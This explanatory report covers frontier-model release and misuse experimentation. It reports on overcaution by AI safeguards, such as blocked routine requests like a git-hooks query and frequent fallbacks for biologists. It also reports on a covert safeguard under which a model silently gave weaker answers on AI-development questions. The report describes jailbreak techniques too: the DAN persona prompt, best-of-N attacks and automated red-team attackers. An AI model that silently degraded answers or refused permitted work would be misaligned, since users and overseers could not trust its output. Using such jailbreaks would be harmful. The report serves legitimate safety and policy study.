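# Public release of frontier language models and the growth of misuse experimentation

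## What happens when a language model is opened to the public

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chat assistants that run on such models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A model is publicly released when anyone can use it through an app or a programming interface (an API, which lets other software send the model requests), or by downloading it and running it on their own machine.

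A developer knows who is using its language model before public release, but mostly does not afterwards. Some of the new users try to find out what harmful things, or things the developer has forbidden, they can get the model to do. This is called misuse experimentation, whatever the user's motive. The safeguards against it are training the model to refuse, automatic filters called classifiers, rules about who gets access, and account monitoring. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards.

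### How a chat model learns to refuse

A raw language model continues whatever text it receives, without distinguishing forbidden requests from others. It learns to refuse in a later round of training, using a method OpenAI (2022) described when it launched ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. The reward model scored the chat model's answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the chat model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI repeated this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), several times. If trainers keep ranking a polite refusal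 above a working plan for fraud, the model becomes more likely to refuse to plan frauds.

The model generalises a tendency from examples rather than following a written rule, so a request unlike any of those examples may not trigger it. OpenAI conceded at launch that small changes of wording could change ChatGPT's answers, that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and that training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. In *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research with an advisory panel from 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out that the human feedback used in training can also be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically flawed.

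Developers try to close the gaps with adversarial training, in which they devise attacks and train the model to resist them, but outsiders then devise others. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. They also cite developers' figures for models released up to July 2025, on which attackers with ten tries got through about half the time. If every try had the same chance of success and none affected the next, a model that blocked 93 per cent of tries would still fail against about half the attackers who made ten, since the chance of blocking all ten is 0.93 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.48. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later tries probably do better than their first.

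Developers try to keep models from learning anything dangerous by removing harmful material from the training text. Bengio and colleagues find this promising for complex harms such as weapons development. But the datasets are too large for anyone to be sure of having removed everything. Some dangerous skills also overlap with those customers pay for, since a model that is good at writing software is also, to some extent, good at attacking it.

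### What classifiers and monitoring add

A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. ChatGPT had one from the start, and OpenAI expected it to miss some harmful text and block some innocent text. Tightening such a filter lets less harmful text through but blocks more innocent text.

Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Its classifiers block responses in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and in most cases a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, Fortune (2026) reported. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model*, the safeguards trigger in under 5 per cent of sessions, and Anthropic itself thought them stricter than ideal. Five per cent of a million sessions would be 50,000 interruptions, many of them presumably for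 students, nurses and programmers with ordinary questions. Anthropic had reason to accept these interruptions because Fable and Mythos, a version reserved for vetted organisations, are "the same underlying model", as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says of the current pair. The public product therefore still has the dangerous capability, and a jailbreak that defeated all of its safeguards would give general users much of what the company withholds from them.

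Monitoring accounts over time can reveal patterns that no check of a single message would. Ten thousand requests for cheerful product descriptions from the same account look like spam, even though any one of them would be unremarkable. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) lists usage quotas, rate limits and reviews of customers' intended uses among its tools, and reports that the company had by then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. However, monitoring often detects misuse after the harmful text has gone out, and someone who loses an account may open another. It also depends on the model running on the developer's computers, where the developer can check a record of its use.

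Every safeguard misses some attacks, so developers combine several, a strategy that Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. The gain depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but still close to one in ten if the same disguise fools both.

### Four activities that can look the same

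People who get forbidden answers out of chatbots fall into four groups by what they are doing, and these groups call for different responses. News coverage tends to treat them as one group.

Curiosity accounts for a lot of misuse experimentation. In December 2022 a 22-year-old student known as Walker got ChatGPT to adopt an unrestricted persona and posted the prompt on Reddit. "I wanted to see if you could get around the restrictions", he told The Washington Post (*Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN*, 2023). Using the persona, the chatbot predicted to the minute when machines would outgrow human control. The person who wrote a later version of the prompt called it "just a fun task" in an interview with Getahun (*Breaking ChatGPT*, 2023), and was also curious how popular the post would get.

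Red-teaming can involve the same prompts as misuse experimentation, but the developer authorises people to break the safeguards so that it can find the weaknesses first. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for privately reporting weaknesses, and the participants put in more than 1,000 hours.

Malicious use is an actual attempt to cause harm. A mild case from OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is spam promoting dubious medical products. A spammer may not need a jailbreak, because an advertisement for a worthless pill reads much like an advertisement for a good one. The number of jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of how many people are using a model maliciously, since it includes many people like Walker and misses many spammers.

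Unintended use is anything the developer did not plan for, harmful or not. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early model trained on web pages, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The good uses OpenAI foresaw were writing assistants, dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition. By July of that year an outside developer had, without breaking any rule, turned GPT-2 into a tool that completes programmers' code, which OpenAI recorded in its timeline of the release.

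Uses of a public model can be hard to classify in practice. OpenAI found people using GPT-3 to role-play racist fantasies, which violated its policies but is hard to class as an attack on anyone in particular. A developer looking at a single message usually cannot tell a curious student from a fraudster, because they differ in what they do with the answer.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

A member of the public can now start probing a frontier model within a minute of hearing about it. Public access reached this point in less than four years, and OpenAI's announcements document most of the steps.

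On 14 February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers, or weights, that determine what a model writes), but declined to release it. It feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version instead and called the decision an experiment. By May it was calling this approach staged release. It would put out larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each, while selected partners examined the biggest ones in private. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

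At first, experimenting with GPT-2 took some technical skill, because users had to download the weights and run them. In May 2019 a developer named Adam King removed that barrier by putting the newly released versions on a public web page where anyone could type. GPT-2 had been trained only to predict the next word, not to refuse requests, so users had nothing to jailbreak. The only safeguard was OpenAI's decision about what to publish, and it was temporary because other groups could build their own copies. By August the company had spoken with more than five that had done so.

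During the pause, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, working as OpenAI's partners, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this was limited evidence because people were running GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see what they did. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

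When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and let outsiders use it only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave misuse as one reason, because the company could change or withdraw access to a hosted model but not to one whose weights it had published. Anyone who wanted to experiment with GPT-3 had to request a place in a private beta and wait, and OpenAI could close their account. Before an app built on the model could go live, reviewers asked how open-ended and risky it was and who its end users would be. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI replaced the waiting list with monitoring and a free content filter, and developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once (OpenAI, 2021).

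Hosting GPT-3 also let OpenAI compare its fears with how people used the model. It had worried most about political disinformation, and it capped the length of GPT-3's output because past propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles. A pilot study then found that such caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI caught hundreds of users misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Because OpenAI could see GPT-3's traffic but not GPT-2's, these findings do not show that only GPT-3 attracted abuse.

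ChatGPT opened on 30 November 2022. It was free and required no programming, so anyone who could write a sentence could test it. OpenAI invited some of this testing through a contest that offered up to $500 in API credits for feedback on problematic outputs. The company does not seem to have expected so many users. The highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 in the first week, according to a press account quoted by the software developer Willison (2023), but the real figure passed one million within five days.

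Walker's prompt appeared within weeks of the launch. He called the persona DAN, for "Do Anything Now", and told Getahun that the prompt had taken about an hour and a half of testing. Others could copy and paste it in seconds. Within days some users found that it no longer worked, and they suspected OpenAI of blocking it. The company declined to comment on DAN, though its technology chief, Mira Murati, had told The Washington Post in December that it was updating ChatGPT's model weekly. Other Reddit users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted numbered versions, the fifth of which went viral in February 2023. Researchers have since begun to collect and study such shared prompts.

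Several of the DAN authors told Getahun that they accepted the need for filters but found ChatGPT's too restrictive. Refusal training may have encouraged the hobby, because each refusal showed users a limit they could try to cross, sometimes one that seemed silly. GPT-2 had no such limits, since it would attempt anything.

### More users and faster releases

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to chief executive Sam Altman's keynote speech, as recorded in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). By October 2025 it had more than 800 million (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026, gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, but this appears to cover all of the company's products, so it is not directly comparable with the ChatGPT figures.

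With 1.2 billion users, even rare behaviour can involve many people. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in ten thousand tries a jailbreak in a given week. That would be 120,000 people, far more than any developer could hire as red-teamers, and each can try more than once.

The models also change while people are testing them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 around 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It also temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 after the launch. With version 5.1, medical and biology questions were to trigger 85 per cent fewer interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, and some users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity. Developers had complained about the interruptions, and the founder of one company that builds on these models told Axios that they were part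 of why its users wanted to rely less on Claude. A jailbreak that failed against Fable 5 might therefore work against 5.1, or the reverse, and researchers had about ten weeks to test this before 5.2 replaced 5.1.

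## Deciding who gets access and when

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer has to decide who may use it, with which safeguards, and how soon. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had worked on OpenAI's release of GPT-2, arranged the options on a range from fully closed systems, through staged release and hosted access, to models that anyone can download. Most decisions about frontier models follow one of five routes.

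| Route | Who can experiment | What the developer can observe | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners only | Staff of organisations the developer has chosen | Most use, unless contracts limit monitoring; partners also report back | Yes, by ending a small number of agreements |
| Waiting list | Applicants, as the developer admits them | Use on its own servers, at a volume its staff can follow | Yes, and it can stop admitting people |
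| Trusted access | Users who pass checks on identity and purpose, with fewer safeguards | Use linked to a verified person or organisation | Yes, one user at a time |
| General release with strong safeguards | Anyone with an account | Use on its own servers, but often not who the user is | Yes, at a cost to customers who rely on the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Almost nothing that happens on other people's machines | No, because copies stay in circulation |

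A waiting list limits how many people experiment with a model, but it does little to limit who they are unless the developer also checks applicants. If the weights are open, users can create an uncensored model by altering a copy so that it no longer refuses requests.

Even a developer that can withdraw access cannot take back what users have already learned or collected. Someone who has used a model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw after their account closes. A competitor may have collected enough of the model's answers to train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation.

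### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could exploit such flaws, and Anthropic expected other developers to build similarly capable models before long, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to make the Preview generally available but hoped to deploy models of that class widely once it had new safeguards.

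By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare, provided each met its security requirements. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. People still had to verify each flaw, report it to the software's maintainers and release a fix, which now took longer than finding the flaw, so giving more organisations a tool for finding flaws would not by itself make software safer.

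In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built yet. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to the public and said the safeguards were robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that access had expanded from a handful of organisations to the general public in less than three months.

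These two statements are hard to reconcile fully. Part of the explanation may be that on 2 June Anthropic hoped for safeguards that were both strong and precise, then settled for strong ones that also blocked a lot of harmless work. It said at launch that it had tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Anthropic also had a commercial reason for speed. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the launch, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

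The restricted version, Mythos 5, went to the existing Glasswing partners on the same day, without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to let a small number of life scientists use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones still in place. Dividing access by field means that an untrustworthy virologist, or someone who steals a virologist's password, does not also get a hacking tool.

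### The terms on which the public got Fable 5

Besides biology and cybersecurity, the classifiers on Fable 5 cover chemistry and attempts at distillation. In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice whenever Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place. The API instead blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and safeguards. Developers can choose to have an Opus model answer automatically. The same classifier decision could therefore give someone chatting a slightly weaker answer but halt a job for a business that had not planned for it.

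The fallback rate of under 5 per cent of sessions averages over very different users. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It widened the block for Fable 5 because it worried about well-resourced groups using the model for dangerous research, and because models had become better at real scientific work. Most biology and chemistry requests now went to Opus, so a biochemist would presumably have met the fallback constantly, while a novelist might never have seen it.

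Anthropic at first hid one further safeguard from users. It disclosed in a paragraph of the 319-page system card that Fable would give weaker answers, without telling the user, to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. A more general argument for hiding a safeguard is that a visible notice lets an attacker see exactly which attempts have failed.

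Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling" in a post that Goldman quoted. A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. By 11 June it had revised the system card to describe an ordinary fallback to Opus. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals.

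The problem is larger than the small share of traffic suggests. A user who knows that some answers are deliberately poor, but cannot tell which, has reason to doubt all the answers in that field. Outside researchers measuring the model's abilities would have the same difficulty, since a low score could reflect either the model's limits or a hidden intervention.

The launch term that troubled large customers most was Anthropic's requirement that prompts and answers for Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days, even when customers used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations, so the change affected organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, under which it had stored nothing. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), the reason is that some attacks are visible only across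 many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work.

Anthropic promised not to train models on these records. By default, its staff cannot read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, but only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system has flagged it. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

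Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the terms, Reuters reported, citing The Verge. Amazon's cloud customers had to agree explicitly to share data with the model's provider before they could run Fable 5, according to AWS documentation. Banks, law firms and drug companies had a more basic problem, because rules often govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports.

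About three months after the launch, Anthropic changed its approach. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the records in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse, and the customer's staff review whatever it flags. OpenAI had announced a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, the month before, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

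The new arrangement should work well against a thief using a company's stolen credentials, since the company wants to catch the thief. It offers less protection if a senior employee or the company itself is misusing the model. *Claude Mythos 5.2* still lists 30-day retention as the default for Anthropic's current restricted model, with exceptions for eligible customers.

### Who qualifies for trusted access

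OpenAI took a different approach in the spring of 2026. A week after Project Glasswing was announced, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less often when vetted users ask for help with defensive security work. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Axios described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

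The programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels of access, Blue and Red. Individual applicants must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Identity verification includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 October 2026, individuals have also needed a physical security key, a small device holding a login credential that can't be copied off it. A stolen password alone will therefore no longer open a trusted account, which is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one.

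Blue members get fewer refusals from two of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI relaxes the standard safeguards on the more capable Astra only for Red members. Organisations need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, and can connect only from internet addresses that OpenAI has listed in advance.

Approval also comes with conditions. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for their own customers. This rule matters because OpenAI has checked the members but not their customers. OpenAI also wants members to use a workspace reserved for internal security work. A commercial contract does not guarantee access to the most permissive models.

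Anthropic divides its verification programmes by profession. Security teams apply to the Cyber Verification Program and life scientists to the Life Sciences Verification Program, and each relaxes only the safeguards relevant to that work. The cybersecurity programme has had three tiers since 6 October and excludes users of the free plan, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Techzine reported that a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July also lets Anthropic ask people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances", which Anthropic did not specify.

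An identity check establishes who someone is, but not what they intend. A licensed security tester can still attack a system without permission. But the check lets the developer act against an identified person, which probably deters some people, and makes it harder for someone who has lost an account to return under a new name.

Restricting access also shuts out people who have done nothing wrong. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, the company removed Blue access from the people affected. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

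### Releasing early or holding back

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. The company releases a series of systems, watches how people use them, and adjusts its safeguards and the next model accordingly. The best argument for this is that developers are bad at predicting misuse, as OpenAI learned from watching how people used GPT-3. Frequent small releases also give schools, companies and governments time to adjust while the models are still limited, whereas a developer that works in secret for years may force them to adjust to a large change all at once.

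The argument depends on early mistakes being small enough to correct. That holds for spam, but much less for a biological weapon or an attack on a hospital's computers. It also depends on the developer being able to see how people use the model, as OpenAI could with GPT-3 but not with GPT-2.

Toby Shevlane argued for more control in *Structured Access* (2022), proposing that developers let people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the software itself. Users benefit from the model but cannot copy it or remove its restrictions, and the developer can tighten the terms if it discovers a problem. Staged release, which Solaiman and her colleagues had defended when OpenAI used it for GPT-2, adds time to study each step before the next.

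The two positions have moved closer together in practice. OpenAI described even GPT-5.4-Cyber as a "limited, iterative deployment" that would start with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Both companies now sell a guarded model to the public and a less guarded one to people they have checked. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence of safety a developer should have before widening access, and who should judge it.

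Critics of restricted access worry about the power it gives the company that controls access. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while promising to sabotage others who tried. He wrote that the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the hidden limits strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Goldman reported both reactions.

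Restricting access can also deprive defenders of tools they need. Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Project Glasswing had roughly 200 members after its June expansion, and the first members included some of the world's richest technology companies. Even if only 200,000 needed access, the project had admitted about one in a thousand.

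The usual reply is that a small group can protect many others. When a partner repairs a flaw in a web browser, everyone who updates the browser benefits. Restricting Mythos also keeps it from attackers while partners make repairs. Anthropic has since tried to reach more defenders indirectly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it is working with security companies to build the model into products that defenders already use, and is offering $35 million in credits for open-source security work.

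This reply is convincing for widely shared software. It is weaker for a program that a hospital or a city council wrote for itself, because no Glasswing partner has a reason to check it. The reply also does not address Howard's complaint, which was about AI research. In that field, the company that sets the restriction competes with the people it restricts, and it would adopt the same policy whether it sincerely feared careless rivals or wanted to hold them back. Outsiders would need some independent check to tell which motive it had.

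### Governments and competitors

Government bodies now test some frontier models before the public can use them. The UK AI Security Institute examined the cybersecurity skills of Mythos 5 and the safeguards on Fable 5. In a brief first attempt, the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would get the model to comply with a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic disclosed this in its launch announcement and released the model anyway. Anthropic considers outside testers' findings when making launch decisions, but it has the final say.

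A US executive order of 2 June 2026 dealt with testing before release. A president can amend or revoke such an order without Congress, so it gives developers less certainty than a statute would. The government can also intervene after release. Within days of Fable 5's launch, it issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to suspend both versions temporarily.

The US government has continued to influence who gets the restricted models. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after getting the government's approval. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only US organisations could use it at first, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, so a bank in Frankfurt might not have got access even if it passed Anthropic's checks. The company was coordinating with the government on admitting others.

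Competition limits how long any of these arrangements can last. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of the Mythos class within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, the defenders' head start would end with those releases, and anyone using the new models could exploit flaws that nobody had yet repaired, however carefully Anthropic had guarded its own models.

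At least one rival seems to have moved faster than predicted. CX Today reported that, about three months after the prediction, OpenAI was preparing to launch Astra, with cybersecurity capabilities labelled "critical".

When rivals are close to matching a model, its developer has a legitimate reason to equip defenders quickly and a commercial reason to sell quickly, and both can lead to the same launch date. The case for waiting alone is also weaker, because another three months of testing delays the danger only if competitors wait too, and the developer may lose customers to them in the meantime.

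### How a poor access decision shows

When approved access is scarce and valuable, some people will sell it, share it or steal it. OpenAI's ban on resale covers members who knowingly pass access on, but theft needs other measures. Anthropic has seen attempted misuse by people using business customers' stolen credentials, which is difficult to detect without watching for unusual behaviour over time. Distillers often work through thousands of fake accounts. If many "trusted" accounts behave in ways that do not fit their owners' stated work, the developer has probably checked identities when granting access but monitored the accounts too little afterwards.

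AI developers get fewer warnings when their rules are too strict, because a user who gives up and goes elsewhere leaves little trace. Helton (2026) did record one small case, from April 2026, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Helton had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer does something such as saving a change to a project. The cybersecurity safeguards blocked the request, possibly because attackers can abuse such scripts, though the scripts are also an everyday part of software development. One account can't show how often this happens. To find out, an AI developer has to sample blocked requests and have people judge them.

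Complaints eventually create pressure to loosen the rules. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Within three months Anthropic had made the hidden safeguard visible, narrowed the biology and cybersecurity blocks, and found a way for large customers to avoid the retention rule.

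A developer that relaxes its terms as evidence comes in may still have been right to start with strict ones, since customers accept loosening more easily than tightening. But the figures that accompany such a change need careful reading. Cybersecurity interventions fell by 60 per cent with Fable 5.1 partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to find software vulnerabilities, which it had blocked in June, though still not to write the code that exploits them. The change gave malicious users a new ability along with everyone else.

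## Testing safeguards before launch and checking them against the first days of use

Evidence on whether a model's safeguards work comes from the tests a developer arranges before launch and from what the public manages once the model is released. The two often seem to contradict each other. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, pointed out that breaking a model looks very easy on Twitter but may look very hard in a company's papers. Davies, who tests safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, attributed much of this difference to people attacking different things. A model may resist requests about biological weapons for hours and still produce something toxic within minutes.

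### Testing before launch

Anthropic began testing Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards by writing a set of realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting software flaws and developing ransomware. It chose tasks that older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so if a tester could not get Fable 5 to do one, the cause was probably a refusal or a block rather than a lack of skill.

Anthropic then built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that does not refuse requests. The attacker could exchange up to 400 messages with its target, go back to an earlier point after being blocked, and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73 per cent of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57 per cent against Opus 4.8, and 5 per cent against Fable 5. A developer can rerun a test like this whenever it adjusts a classifier, but doing so with a team of people would be slow and expensive.

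OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and planned to continue after release. Thousands of GPUs can run at once, so these hours cannot be compared with hours of human work.

Bug bounties bring in people who may think of attacks that the developer's own staff did not. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased system. The figure of 1,000 hours comes from the bounty for Fable 5, which Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic estimated it from about 100,000 attempts, or 36 seconds each, and the participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5. They found no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones, both on simpler tasks. A private contest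 on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants could not use the API, which ruled out heavy automation, and could not rewind a conversation after a block, but real attackers may be able to do both.

Testing a stand-in assumes that different models fail on the same attacks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this assumption on 150 small models. The base models had learned from the same data but with different random seeds, which set a model's initial weights and the order of its training text. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training, then tried more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts on the resulting models. Two models built on the same base broke on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. When the bases shared only their training data, the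 correlation fell to 0.811, and the attack that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in only 27 per cent of pairs. The models had no separate classifiers, so the finding applies to learned refusals. It is less of a problem for the Fable 5 bounty, because Anthropic used the same classifier on Opus 4.8, although it had to train afresh a second component that reads the model's internal activity.

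Some specialist firms got further than the bounty participants in far fewer hours. Trajectory Labs found a way to make Opus 4.8, behind Fable-like safeguards, exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware out of the model and failed. A partner that Anthropic did not name tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

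The UK AI Security Institute tested the launch version of the safeguards. Within a few hours it found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but it could not reliably get the model to finish a long one. Before launch, Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the institute and others had found no universal jailbreak, Quartz (2026) reported. That claim is consistent with the institute's account, but the institute was still improving its attack when the model went on sale.

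Government testers can examine only what the developer gives them. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic let the institute test Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1 before its release in September.

### Success rates

The most common measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Evaluators can compute it automatically for thousands of requests, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but the result depends heavily on who attacks and who judges the answers.

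Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, in categories from copyright infringement to child safety. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks, using two methods on all three targets, one that adapted its prompts to the target's replies and one that made a single persuasive attempt. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful. The success rate was 5.76 per cent for Opus 4.8, 2.72 per cent for Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent for the newer Fable 5.1.

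Of all the attempts they reviewed, the strictest judge called 20 per cent harmful and the most lenient 66.5 per cent, so the reported rate could have more than tripled depending on which judge a researcher used. Franco also had to use a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, and some of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness may be due to the attacker being stronger.

The average of 8.19 per cent also obscures large differences between types of request, so it is a poor guide to the risk from any one of them, such as ransomware. Persuasion worked on 45.6 per cent of requests about psychological manipulation with Fable 5.1, while both Fable models provided almost nothing on exploit development or ransomware. The looser cybersecurity rules that Anthropic introduced with 5.1 therefore probably do not explain its higher overall rate.

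### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute prefers to measure how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This better reflects the position of a serious attacker, who wants a method that keeps working across many requests rather than one lucky answer.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. In each test, an expert red-teamer tried to get the system to answer questions about biological misuse that it had been trained to refuse. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long, although the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

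The increase is real, but some of it comes from how the two attacks began. On the first system, the expert found and used a vulnerability that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. On the second, the expert had to invent a new attack. This difference matters a lot to an attacker, because a ready-made method requires little skill. But the factor of 40 partly reflects whether an old attack still worked, and another pair of models might have given a very different number.

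The measure also does not reflect the quality of the answers. The institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. It expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

Jailbreaking times vary widely even with the same team of attackers. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different developers, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. The main reason seems to be how much each company has invested in safeguards, and against which harms. Requests that could aid biological misuse have few innocent purposes compared with, say, requests for code,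 so a developer can block them firmly without annoying many customers, and several developers have built classifiers specifically for them.

Models do not seem to become much safer just by becoming more capable. The UK AI Security Institute used data from a public attack competition to compare models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

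More recent results come from tests of individual models, mainly for cyberattacks.

| System | Misuse tested | Expert time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system in the trends report | Biological | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, from a public method |
| Second system, six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, from a new method |
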